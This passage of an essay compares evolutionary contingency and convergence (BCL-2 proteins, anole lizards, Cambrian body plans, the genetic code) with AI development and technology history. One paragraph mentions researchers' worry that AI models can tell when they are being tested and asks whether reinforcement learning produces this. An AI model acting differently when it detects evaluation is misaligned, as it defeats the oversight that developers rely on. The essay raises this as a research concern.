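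The eventual fading is partly an assumption, since models of this type must end up with the same mix of sequences as the natural protein family. In Page's terms, they are outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent. The fading can also take an extremely long time. *Emergent time scales of epistasis in protein evolution* (Di Bari, Bisardi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the family to which TEM-1 belongs. The sequences long differed from their starting point by no more than about 50%, then slowly reached the 75% difference typical of natural relatives, which can correspond to about a billion years of evolution.

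### The same function, built differently

Xie and colleagues describe present-day BCL-2 proteins as largely "physical anecdotes of their particular unpredictable histories". That fairly describes the proteins' sequences, but in the same experiment proteins evolved the required binding 24 times out of 24. The separate histories converged on function (the proteins did the same job) but not on implementation (they did it in different ways).

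Selection can often find a working design even on a rugged landscape. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe an experiment on more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme. The landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill routes still led to the highest one. Li and colleagues suggest that ruggedness may make it harder to predict which peak each population will reach, more than it traps populations.

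The pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. *Convergent Evolution of Hemoglobin Function in High-Altitude Andean Waterfowl Involves Limited Parallelism* compares eight pairs of related highland and lowland birds. In six of the pairs, the highland birds had evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more strongly. Some of the mutations responsible were unique to one population, some had arisen more than once, and some had spread through interbreeding.

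The difference in implementation has no practical effect as long as a protein only has to do its present job in its present conditions, but it can matter when the job changes. Xie and colleagues tested this by selecting for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that had never evolved in the family's history. Human MCL-1 evolved this ability easily. Two evolved versions of human BCL-2, which had gained NOXA binding and so bound the same two partners as MCL-1, both died out. These versions could still evolve in other ways, because they lost NOXA binding again in a separate experiment.

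Hidden differences can also help. In another experiment that Li and colleagues review, researchers let bacteria accumulate mutations in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein while selecting for yellow fluorescence. When they then selected for green fluorescence, these populations adapted faster and reached higher fitness than populations without the stored mutations. They also took more varied routes, which made the outcome less predictable.

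A difference in implementation also matters for later modifications, because a change that improves one version may ruin another, as the failed transfers between BCL-2 proteins showed. Neural networks with equal test scores can likewise behave differently on new kinds of input. So if competition forces AI companies to the same level of performance, the effect of an early intervention in how they build their systems may seem to have disappeared even though it persists. But that effect could prove harmful or never matter.

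Xie and colleagues advise protein engineers to start from several distantly related proteins, because each may lead to functions that the others cannot reach. The same reasoning gives some support to maintaining several approaches to AI, even when they perform equally well, if future conditions are uncertain and switching between approaches would be difficult.

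## Animals and plants that evolved the same forms independently

Dolphins descend from land mammals, and sharks descend from ancestors that never left the sea, yet both have a streamlined body, a fin on the back and a powerful tail. Ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles that died out in the age of the dinosaurs, had much the same shape. Biologists treat such cases as natural replays because lineages with different histories faced similar conditions for millions of years. These cases resemble the historical difference experiments with bacteria, except that nobody controlled the conditions or recorded the starting points.

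### Many routes and few destinations

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Evolution* (2010) that cases like these show evolution is predictable. Blount and colleagues quote him: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." In his view, there are only a few good ways to swim, fly or see, and selection has repeatedly produced them from very different ancestors. He even thinks something very like a human was inevitable.

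Conway Morris draws on examples from across the living world. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. Some earlier reptiles looked so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook them for dinosaurs. Burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling frogs evolved separately in Madagascar and Asia. Asia has no counterpart to Madagascar's poisonous mantella frogs, but the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics resemble them closely, and he counts that as a match. Accepting matches from any region makes his thesis hard to refute, since a form missing from one region may turn up in another.

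Conway Morris accepts that accidents of history determined which of Lenski's populations began to use citrate. But most other microbes can use it, and some wild *E. coli* do so with genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He therefore calls the contingency genuine but "of only parochial relevance". That is fair if the question is whether some bacteria somewhere will use citrate, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular population will, since only one of Lenski's twelve did.

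The standard example of convergence is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of a closed chamber. Both vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, have camera eyes. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had, at most, a very simple organ for sensing light. Even some single-celled plankton, the warnowiids, have a structure like a camera eye.

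Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes are built differently. A vertebrate's retina grows out of the developing brain. Its light-sensitive cells point away from the light, and the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. A cephalopod's retina develops from the skin. Its cells face the light and the fibres leave from behind, so it has no blind spot. An octopus focuses by moving its lens, while a human changes the lens's shape. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, add that molluscs have no internal bone, so they cannot form the ring of bone that supports the eye in many vertebrates.

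The eye's optics converged, but the wiring and supporting parts still reflect ancestry. Vertebrates have kept the blind spot throughout their history, probably because removing it would mean rebuilding an eye that already works.

### The lizards of the Greater Antilles

The *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of the Caribbean allow a better test of how often evolution repeats itself than a list of striking resemblances, which cannot show frequency. Researchers can compare nearly all the anole species on four large islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, which have similar climates and habitats. According to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*, anoles began to colonise these islands about 40 million years ago.

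Losos, Glor and colleagues, in *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence*, describe six body types that recur across the islands, each named after the part of the habitat where it usually lives. Twig anoles, for example, have short legs, a tail that can grip and a pattern like lichen, as Yong (2013) describes in *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*. The number of species of each type varies greatly:

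| Body type | Puerto Rico | Jamaica | Hispaniola | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twig | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Crown-giant | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Trunk-ground | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Trunk-crown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Grass-bush | 3 | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Trunk | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| None of the six | 0 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Two histories could have produced this pattern. Each type might have evolved once and then spread to the other islands, which would make the twig anoles of Cuba and Jamaica close relatives. Or the lizards might have diversified separately on each island, which would make Jamaican twig anoles more closely related to other Jamaican anoles than to Cuban twig anoles. The zoologist Ernest Williams had argued from their skeletons that they evolved separately, but his methods did not convince everyone.

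In *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998) used DNA to test whether lizards on different islands had evolved the same body types independently. The team measured 10 to 15 lizards from each of 46 species. In an interview for Sridhar's *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (2020), the biologist Jonathan Losos recalls that collecting these measurements took more than a decade. The team then built a family tree from the DNA and used it to infer what the ancestors had looked like. Losos worked out many of these ancestral forms by hand. The tree showed that the body types had evolved independently.

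The resemblances could still be coincidental. In *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, Mahler, Ingram and colleagues point out that any group with many species will contain some lookalikes by chance. Picking out the best-matched pairs therefore proves very little. To avoid this, the team measured 100 of the 119 species on the four islands, including those without an obvious counterpart. They published the results as *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013).

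Losos, one of the researchers, explains their two tests in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013). In the first, they used traits such as limb length, head length and the number of scales on the toe pads to find each species' closest match on another island. They then simulated evolution many times to see how close the matches would be by chance. The real matches were, on average, much closer than the simulated ones.

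The second test also used the family tree. The researchers fitted a version of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with several targets, each representing an adaptive peak, and looked for the fewest peaks that would account for all the species. Unrelated lineages had moved to the same peak far more often than expected by chance.

The match between the islands is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Twenty-one species belong to none of the six types. One Cuban species lives beside streams and is partly aquatic, another lives on rock walls, and a species on Hispaniola lives in leaf litter. All but one of the 21 are on Cuba and Hispaniola, the two largest islands, which also have all six types. This fits the conclusion of Mahler and colleagues that the available area affects whether lineages reach new peaks.

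Losos thought the lizards contradicted Gould. Gould replied that they were too recent and too constrained to test his idea, which concerned the origin of animal body plans. Kevin de Queiroz, who had worked on the 1998 study, made a similar point in a comment on the Anole Annals article. He said Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but perhaps not that the same general types would. Mahler answered that Gould had also applied his argument to the evolution of mammals and predatory birds during the period when the anoles were diversifying. Whichever reading of Gould is right, all four replays began with an anole, so they are strong evidence about how anoles evolve on Caribbean islands but not about whether anoles had to exist.

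### The same job done by different animals

Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood and eat them. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grub out with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye chisels with its teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. Each lineage adapted the body parts it already had. Blount and colleagues object to calling this convergence, because the animals share a niche but have evolved very different anatomy for it.

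They describe two other ways in which history can prevent convergence. Lineages may find different solutions to the same problem. For example, some plants avoid being eaten by growing thorns, others by producing poisons, and others by being hard to see. A lineage may also get stuck on a lower peak of the adaptive landscape, where better forms exist but any small change would reduce its fitness.

New Zealand is a larger-scale test of convergence. It had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its animals and plants came to look like no others. It had flightless parrots and wrens, giant eagles, enormous snails, and large flightless birds called moas. One of its bats spends much of its time on the ground. This is evidence against the view, held by some supporters of convergence, that life on an Earth-like planet would look much like life here. Time makes as much difference as distance, since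 the world of the dinosaurs also had little in common with present-day faunas.

These comparisons are looser than the one between the Caribbean islands, since New Zealand's climate and isolation may also have contributed. But they show how much the outcome can depend on which groups are present at the start. Those groups were similar across the Caribbean islands but different in New Zealand.

### The missing denominator

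Supporters of convergence can point to traits that have evolved many times. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that C4 photosynthesis, a variant that helps plants save water, has evolved at least 61 times. CAM, another water-saving variant, has evolved at least 66 times. Sceptics can list organisms that evolved only once, including elephants, the platypus, chameleons, kiwis, octopuses and the desert plant *Welwitschia*, which has only two leaves.

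Whether a form counts as unique or convergent depends on how exact a match has to be. The octopus is unique as a whole animal, but its eye is the most famous case of convergence. Chameleons are supposedly unique too, but Losos calls a group of slow-moving Cuban anoles their doubles.

Estimating the probability of convergence requires counting both the lineages that converged and those that faced the same conditions but evolved differently. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals. If six lineages of predators had the opportunity, sabre teeth were close to inevitable, but if 500 did, they were a rare accident. Biologists seldom know which figure is closer to the truth, because it is easy to overlook lineages that never evolved a trait. The anole study is unusually informative because it included the species that had no match.

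Failures to converge are also easy to misread. Two lineages may have evolved differently because of their histories, or because their environments differed in ways nobody measured. A fish study published in October 2026 suggests that the second explanation deserves more attention.

### Relatedness, environment and complexity

Blount and colleagues found one fairly consistent trend in the comparisons from nature: close relatives converge more often than distant ones. When they converge, they also use the same genes more often. Close relatives share developmental systems and sometimes inherit the same useful variants from a common ancestral population. But they also tend to live in similar ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of ancestry from that of the environment.

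*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) studies ten lineages of small livebearing fish that independently colonised springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a gas that blocks respiration and kills most animals. The lineages span 40 million years of divergence, and the more closely related ones did not live in more similar springs, so the study could separate the effects of ancestry from those of environment.

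The researchers measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the fishes' gills. For each of the 45 pairs, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both members compared with relatives in ordinary water. The count ranged from 0 to 412. Pairs from springs with similar chemistry, temperature and climate shared more shifts, but relatedness had no detectable effect. Some of what looks like the influence of history may therefore come from differences between environments that seem the same.

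This does not overturn the general trend. Hydrogen sulfide disrupts cell machinery that all these fish inherited, and they detoxify the sulfide with equally ancient enzymes, so even distant relatives had the same few options. Tobler and colleagues think ancestry may matter more in other tissues. Their estimate is also uncertain enough that relatedness could have a moderate effect. Three species that share one spring showed similar gene activity but little evidence of the same changes in their DNA, which matches the pattern in the bacteria and the BCL-2 proteins.

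Lineages may also evolve more similar solutions when a trait has to meet more requirements. Suppose two genes control a body part and selection requires only that their activity levels add up to 10. Levels of 9 and 1 would work, and so would 5 and 5. If the first level must also exceed the second by 2, only 6 and 4 will work. Jiang and colleagues simulated this idea with 20 lineages and 50 regulatory genes, which turn the activity of other genes up or down. Lineages that started with different patterns of gene activity stayed different if selection acted on few traits and became more alike if it acted on many.

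This could help explain why vertebrates, cephalopods and insects use some of the same regulatory genes to build their very different eyes. The usual explanation is that they all inherited a simple precursor. In the simulations no precursor was necessary, because few combinations of genes could do such a complex job. But the simulated lineages did share an inherited set of regulatory genes, and they ended up less alike when the effects of those genes could also evolve.

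Complexity can also make an outcome harder to reach. In the simulations, fitness generally ended up lower when selection acted on more traits. Scossa and colleagues observe that caffeine, a fairly simple molecule, has evolved in several groups of plants, while paclitaxel, a complex molecule used as a cancer drug, occurs in very few. They doubt that this pattern holds for every kind of complexity, because C4 photosynthesis is also complex but evolved dozens of times.

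### Trees evolved many times, but vascular plants evolved once

A feature can be convergent and still depend on an accident. Trees, in the everyday sense of tall, long-lived plants with a woody trunk, are not a single evolutionary group. The dragon tree is more closely related to asparagus than to an oak, and tree ferns are more closely related to small ferns than to dragon trees or oaks. Trees evolved independently many times, but this does not show that plants were bound to produce them.

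But every tree is a vascular plant, one with internal tissue for carrying water and sugars. According to the current consensus, vascular plants evolved only once, more than 420 million years ago, and the first ones were small. Once they existed, trees were very likely to evolve, but without them there might have been no trees. This is nested contingency, in which a feature evolves repeatedly, but only among the descendants of a group that might never have evolved. Similarly, the body shape shared by sharks and dolphins evolved several times among animals with a backbone, while squid and lobsters, which also hunt in the sea, look quite different.

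Asking what a convergent feature depends on is therefore more useful than asking whether it is convergent or contingent. The answer varies with how the feature is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, tree ferns no longer qualify, and trees depend on the later evolution of seed plants. If any tall organism that lives on sunlight counts as a tree, vascular tissue may not be necessary. *Prototaxites*, an extinct organism that was not a vascular plant, grew up to 8 metres tall, so there was at least one other way to reach that height.

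Many independent origins are strong evidence that a feature is convergent, but the single origin of vascular plants is only weak evidence that they were an accident. The first lineage to acquire a feature may spread so fast that it leaves no room for a second. If so, the feature might appear in every replay of evolution and still have a single origin in each.

The anoles support this objection. Most of the body types evolved only once on any given island, and Losos and colleagues think that the first lineage to fill a niche kept the others out. Introduced anoles also fail to spread where a similar species already lives, but spread where there is none. A biologist who knew only Cuba might have attributed the single origin of most types there to luck. Conway Morris adds that some traits that seem to have evolved once may have evolved several times. For example, chloroplasts, the parts of plant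 cells that carry out photosynthesis, may have arisen more than once and become too similar to tell apart.

A single origin is stronger evidence that something might never have evolved when there is independent evidence that an accident made it possible. For example, mammals diversified greatly after an asteroid impact, unrelated to any trait of theirs, wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. No comparable accident seems to have led to vascular tissue. There is therefore better evidence that trees depend on vascular plants than that vascular plants might never have evolved.

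Nested contingency suggests that people who want to prevent a convergent outcome could block something it depends on. Someone trying to keep the ancient Earth free of trees could have cut down every tall plant, but would have failed as soon as they missed one. Stopping the first vascular plants would have been far easier, though only before they spread. In AI, some researchers worry about models being able to tell when they are being tested. Developers could check every new model for this ability, or they could find out what it depends on. One hypothesis is that it arises readily only when a model learns from the consequences of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning. If that is right, developers could limit such training, although a model might also learn about tests from text that describes them. But reinforcement learning also makes models more useful, so competing companies have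 strong reasons to adopt it, and blocking a precondition works only if developers would not all arrive at it anyway.

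## How animal body plans became fixed

The backbone that sharks and dolphins share is part of their body plan, the basic arrangement of parts common to a large group of animals. At some stage of life, chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, have a stiff rod along the back, with a nerve cord above it and muscles in repeated blocks. Arthropods, such as insects and crabs, have a jointed outer skeleton and a nerve cord along the belly. Biologists call the broadest such groups phyla and recognise about 35 of them.

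Nearly all the phyla that fossilise well first appear in or just before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, describes this burst of new body plans as unmatched in the four billion years before it or the half-billion since. The burst took place over millions of years. According to Budd and Jackson (2016), in *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian and the origins of the crown group*, the oldest Cambrian rocks contain mostly burrows and tubes of uncertain origin, and important parts of today's variety were present by about 515 million years ago. Many of the fossils are early relatives of living phyla rather than full members. Some soft-bodied phyla have left almost no fossils, so nobody knows when they originated.

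The basic forms of animals therefore seem to have become fixed in an early period and stayed fixed for half a billion years. This was a lock-in only if other sets of body plans were possible. How such a lock-in could end depends partly on why new body plans stopped appearing.

### Gould and the Burgess Shale

Much of Gould's *Wonderful Life* is about the Burgess Shale, a deposit in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied animals from the middle of the Cambrian. The palaeontologist Harry Whittington and his colleagues had re-examined these fossils and found many that seemed to fit no living phylum. *Opabinia*, for example, had five eyes and a flexible trunk with a claw at the end. Gould concluded that animals had a greater number of basic body plans then than they have now, and that luck largely decided which ones survived. If evolution were replayed, he argued, *Pikaia*, a small swimmer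 that he took for an early chordate, might die out, and vertebrates would never evolve.

Gould's claim was about disparity, meaning how much animals differ in form, not about the number of species. The some 400,000 known species of beetle, for example, are all built in much the same way. Critics replied that Cambrian disparity looked high partly because specialists had given so many odd fossils a high-ranking group of their own. They also accused Whittington's side of hindsight, since a small early difference can look fundamental once large groups have descended from the animals that had it. Gould took up these objections in *The disparity of the Burgess Shale arthropod fauna* (1991) and urged palaeontologists to measure form directly.

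In *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian*, Briggs, Fortey and Wills (1992) compared Cambrian and living arthropods and found them about equally disparate. They argued that some fossils seemed "problematic" largely because the classification was designed around living animals, and thought the Cambrian explosion might need no special evolutionary explanation. Their result counts against Gould's view that disparity has shrunk, but it implies that arthropods reached something like their present range of form very early. It doesn't show whether the surviving groups survived by luck.

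*Clades reach highest morphological disparity early in their evolution* (Hughes, Gerber and Wills, 2013) later looked for the same pattern in many more groups. It traced disparity through the history of 98 groups of animals and calculated a "centre of gravity" for each. A group whose variety was spread evenly over its lifetime would score 0.5, and one that was most varied early on would score less. Mass extinctions had cut 35 of the histories short. The other 63 scored below 0.5 on average, and scores clearly below 0.5 were three times as common as scores clearly above it. The tendency did not weaken between the Cambrian and the present, so whatever causes it also acts on much younger groups.

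A group that evolves a wide range of forms early can still expand that range later. *Evolution of metazoan morphological disparity* (Deline, Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) compared animals across the kingdom and found that five major phyla, including arthropods and chordates, had expanded far beyond the range of forms seen in the Cambrian. This seems to conflict with the 1992 result for arthropods, but comparisons within one phylum and across the kingdom can give different results. The paper also attributes the wide gaps between living groups to the extinction of intermediate forms. If so, Cambrian animals were less sharply divided into types than their descendants are, which supports the critics' point about hindsight.

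### Why some genes are so hard to change

One explanation for the stability of body plans is that changes early in an embryo's development affect much of what forms later. Genes switch other genes on and off in a long sequence. Early in the sequence, they mark out the region that will become, say, the gut. Other genes then shape the gut, and the last to act carry out the finished tissue's functions, such as making digestive enzymes. A mutation that misplaces the whole region therefore affects everything that should later form there, whereas a mutation in an enzyme affects digestion.

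The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this kind of dependence generative entrenchment. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, picture development as a network with arrows from each element to the elements it affects. An element's entrenchment is how much of the network you can reach by following the arrows from it. In the simplest models, the probability that a change to an element is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of elements downstream of it.

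Suppose, for illustration, that each part that depends on a feature has a 90% chance of still working after the feature changes, independently of the others. The chance that all of them still work is about 35% with ten dependent parts and 0.5% with fifty. A feature can therefore become almost impossible to change because so many parts depend on it, even if it is not the best one available.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by modifying a simulation by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In the original, random mutations rewired networks of 20 genes and 20 connections, and losing any original connection reduced fitness by the same amount. After 1,000 generations, about 45% of the connections had been lost at random despite selection. When Wimsatt and Schank made the fitness penalty depend on how many genes lay downstream of the lost connection, about half of the connections still disappeared,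 but almost all of these had few genes downstream. Even modest differences in the penalty were enough to protect the entrenched connections.

In *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* (2006), the developmental biologist Eric Davidson and the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin proposed that entrenchment is strongest in small circuits of regulatory genes, which they called kernels. Each kernel only marks out where one body part will form. Its genes depend on one another so heavily that if one stops working, the whole circuit fails and the embryo will probably lack that part.

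Sea urchins and starfish have such a circuit for starting gut development. Their last common ancestor lived about half a billion years ago, yet the connections between the circuit's six genes are the same in both, while the connections around it have changed. A second probable kernel helps start heart development in both fruit flies and vertebrates, although the finished hearts are very different.

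In this account, kernels evolved in the ordinary way, while little yet depended on them. Evolution could later add to them but no longer take them apart, so it mostly changed genes that act later in development. Davidson and Erwin predicted that biologists would find a kernel behind every body part that is specific to a phylum, but in 2006 they had only these two detailed examples, and they had pieced the heart circuit together from many separate studies. Experiments that break a kernel in a living animal can show that it is entrenched now, but not that it was already entrenched in the Cambrian. Budd and Jackson object that nobody had published a family tree showing when such constraints arose. They also see no reason why the constraints should coincide with phyla, which are ranks that people chose.

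### The middle of development changes least

Embryos of the same phylum often start out differently, become most similar midway, when the body plan takes shape, and then diverge again. Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass. If the number of later steps were all that mattered, the earliest stages, rather than the middle ones, should be the most alike across species. *Developmental hourglass* (2024) lists studies that measured the pattern in chordates, arthropods, echinoderms (the phylum of sea urchins and starfish), molluscs and nematode worms. The pattern doesn't match phyla perfectly. Among chordates, for instance, *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* (2026) notes that the similarity is more consistent within vertebrates than across the phylum.

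The hourglass is hard to explain with a simple version of entrenchment, as Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge. They suspect that early steps are entrenched within each lineage, but that development can reach nearly the same middle stage by several routes. *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution* (2026) reviews another hypothesis, that some processes are hard to change because they share signals or genes with others, so a mutation that alters one tissue disturbs several more. If these links are densest in the middle of development, changes at that stage would do the most harm.

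Another possible explanation doesn't require mutations to be harmful. *Inter-embryo gene expression variability recapitulates the hourglass pattern of evo-devo* (Liu, Frochaux and colleagues, 2020) compared genetically identical fruit fly embryos. Differences in gene activity between these embryos also followed the hourglass, although natural selection could not have produced them. The paper suggests that genes active in mid-development are harder to disturb. If so, the middle stage may have stayed the same partly because many mutations have little effect on it, as well as because others are fatal.

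### The alternative explanation: occupied niches

New body plans may also have stopped appearing because existing animals had filled the available niches. The early Cambrian seas contained few competitors, so an animal with a new and clumsy design could survive long enough for its descendants to improve. Later, a newcomer had to compete with specialists from the start. The first weak citrate users in Lenski's flasks had a similar problem, as do some introduced anoles. Budd and Jackson describe the disagreement as whether evolution stopped producing radically new forms or kept producing ones that could not survive.

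Mass extinctions ought to help distinguish the explanations, because they remove competitors but leave the survivors' development unchanged. The worst was at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, when 80 to 90% of marine species died out. *A comparative study of diversification events* (Erwin, Valentine and Sepkoski, 1987) compared the diversification of marine animals in the Cambrian and Ordovician with the one after this extinction. Both lasted a little over 180 million years, but the earlier one produced many phyla and classes (the next rank down), while the later one produced neither.

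The extinction killed many competing species but left few niches empty, so the lack of new body plans afterwards is weaker evidence for the developmental explanation than it first appears. Foster and Twitchett, in *Functional diversity of marine ecosystems after the Late Permian mass extinction event*, sorted 1,770 genera of seabed animals by where they lived relative to the sea floor, how they moved and how they fed. Between 62 and 74% of the genera disappeared, but only one way of life vanished worldwide, that of animals that lay half-buried in one spot and fed on the sediment. One new way of life appeared, when some sea lilies became able to move about. They compare the oceans to a ship with a skeleton crew, in which a few individuals still filled every post.

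Some regions did lose many ways of life. The tropics were badly affected but later recovered, probably because survivors with other habits moved in from higher latitudes. Animals that already had a suitable design could therefore fill any open niche there. Erwin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1987. They attributed the results to a difference in opportunity, since the survivors of the Permian extinction already had many body plans and ways of life, whereas the first animals had started from a few.

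So the end-Permian extinction is a weak test of the two explanations. Other evidence suggests that empty niches are not enough by themselves. Hughes, Gerber and Wills found that few of the groups that arose just after mass extinctions had high early disparity. They could not separate the effects of ecology and development, but they think new traits are more likely to trigger high early disparity than cleared habitats are. In a statement from the University of Bath (2013), Sylvain Gerber gave the examples of dinosaurs that evolved wings and fish that evolved legs, which let them use resources their relatives could not.

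Specialists remain divided over whether occupied niches or less flexible development better explains the lack of new body plans. Jablonski reports that Erwin and Valentine, in a later joint work, could not agree on how much weight to give each explanation. He points out that a decisive experiment would require a time machine to swap modern and Cambrian animals. If modern animals produced new body plans in an empty Cambrian sea, occupied niches would be the main obstacle today. If Cambrian animals produced them in a crowded modern sea, their more flexible development would be the better explanation.

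Part of the pattern may need neither explanation. Budd and Jackson simulated family trees in which lineages split and died out at random. Groups that stayed small for long were likely to go extinct, so those that survived to the end had usually branched early. The faster a group diversified, the earlier the last common ancestor of its surviving members appeared. Living phyla are therefore a biased sample, and their early origins are partly what we would expect of any old group that survived. The simulations do not explain why the basic features of phyla then changed so little.

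### Size, diet and habitat went on changing

Most features of animals did not become fixed. The first animals with the chordate body plan were swimmers a few centimetres long, and their descendants include tuna, snakes, bats and blue whales. Within about ten million years of the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, mammals had produced bats and the first relatives of whales to enter the sea. *Early bursts of body size and shape evolution are rare* found little evidence across many groups of animals that size and shape change rapidly at first and then slow down.

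Ways of life also multiplied long after the body plans appeared. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* (2015) points out that one plan can support many ways of life, as in snails and bivalves, and that animals with very different plans can live in the same way. Tuna and squid, for example, are both fast-swimming predators. Knowing an animal's phylum therefore tells you little about what it eats or where it lives.

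History still affected how animals made these changes. Several groups of four-legged vertebrates have returned to the water, but none has regained true fins with the bony rays of a fish. Instead, their legs evolved into flippers, which do the same job with the bones of a limb.

### The genetic code

The genetic code is an older and even more widespread example of a fixed feature. Cells read genes three letters at a time. Each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of twenty amino acids or for a signal to stop, and nearly all living things use the same assignments. In *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968), Francis Crick proposed that these assignments might be a "frozen accident". Chance could have determined which triplet stood for which amino acid, but once cells had many proteins, changing any assignment would have altered most of those proteins at once and killed the cell.

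The table does not look random, however, because triplets that differ by a single letter often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones, so many copying errors do little harm. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst kept the table's groups of triplets but shuffled the amino acids among them. Of a million shuffled codes, only one limited the damage from errors better than the real code. Natural selection may have improved the code before it froze, or the tolerance may be a by-product of new amino acids taking over triplets from similar ones as the code grew.

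Either way, chance could still have played a large role. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to shuffle twenty amino acids among twenty groups. If one in a million is better than the real code, there are more than two trillion better codes. The evidence that the code is frozen is much stronger than the evidence that it was an accident.

Even the frozen genetic code has exceptions, and they fit the idea of entrenchment. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in our cells, have their own small genome. In humans it encodes only 13 proteins, and its code differs from the standard one at a few triplets, presumably because so little depended on them. Engineers can also make changes that natural selection could not make through a single mutation, because all the dependent genes have to change as well. In 2019 Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge rewrote the genome of *E. coli* at more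 than 18,000 places to make a strain that works without three of the 64 triplets.

### Is AI in its Cambrian?

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, applies the history of body plans to AI. Many early animals left no descendants, and the others founded the major groups alive today, so events in the Cambrian determined much about life today. If AI develops in the same way, the article argues, people have more influence over it now than they ever will again.

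For early intervention in AI to last in the same way, more than one kind of AI future must still be possible, and something must hold early choices in place once people have made them. The fossil record cannot establish that other outcomes were possible for animals, much less for AI. In the developmental account, early choices would persist because a growing number of things depend on them. In the ecological account, they would persist because successful incumbents keep newcomers out.

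The weights of today's models are unlikely to act as a kernel, because developers can discard them and start again from random ones. In some neural networks, the effects of an early phase of training are hard to undo, but they need not outlast the network. Features that many separate parties rely on are more likely to become entrenched. These might include software interfaces, training data passed from one generation of models to the next, or laws that companies and courts have adapted to, as railway builders adapted to a track gauge. Incumbent companies could also make change difficult by controlling chips or customers, but only for as long as they stayed dominant.

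Entrenched features of AI would also have to survive deliberate redesign. Embryos have to work at every stage of evolution, whereas engineers can change a component together with everything that depends on it, as Chin's laboratory did with a genome. The comparison with the Cambrian is therefore weaker where one organisation controls all the dependent parts, and stronger where thousands of organisations would have to change at the same time. It also gets weaker as AI makes rewriting software cheaper.

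Even if all these conditions held, people who act early might fix less than they hope. Someone who had secured the survival of the first chordates would have ensured that later animals had a nerve cord along the back, but would not have determined whether those animals ate plants or other animals. An early choice of AI architecture could likewise last for decades while the uses of AI and the people who control it kept changing. The analogy also doesn't show how soon people would need to act. The Cambrian burst took tens of millions of years, and fossils can't show how many years correspond to it in AI, or whether the period of greatest influence was already ending when the article appeared.

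## Inventions made twice and technologies that stuck

The history of technology is a closer analogy to AI development than the fossil record is, because people developed technologies on purpose, usually for profit or power. It includes many inventions that several people made independently, and some early choices that later users could hardly undo. The essay "The future of AI is already written" relies on the independent inventions. It comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

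### The case for convergence

Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now. Each invention needs earlier ones, as telescopes needed ground lenses, and once those exist, someone usually makes it soon after. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

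Societies without contact also came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, currency, and a monarch whose officials collected taxes. Barnett and his co-founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They cite the camera eye as a biological parallel, though only its optics converged.

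The founders also argue that governments cannot suppress a technology that gives a large advantage nothing else can provide. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they say it was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The founders accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

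In their view, AI that can do any job belongs with nuclear weapons, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

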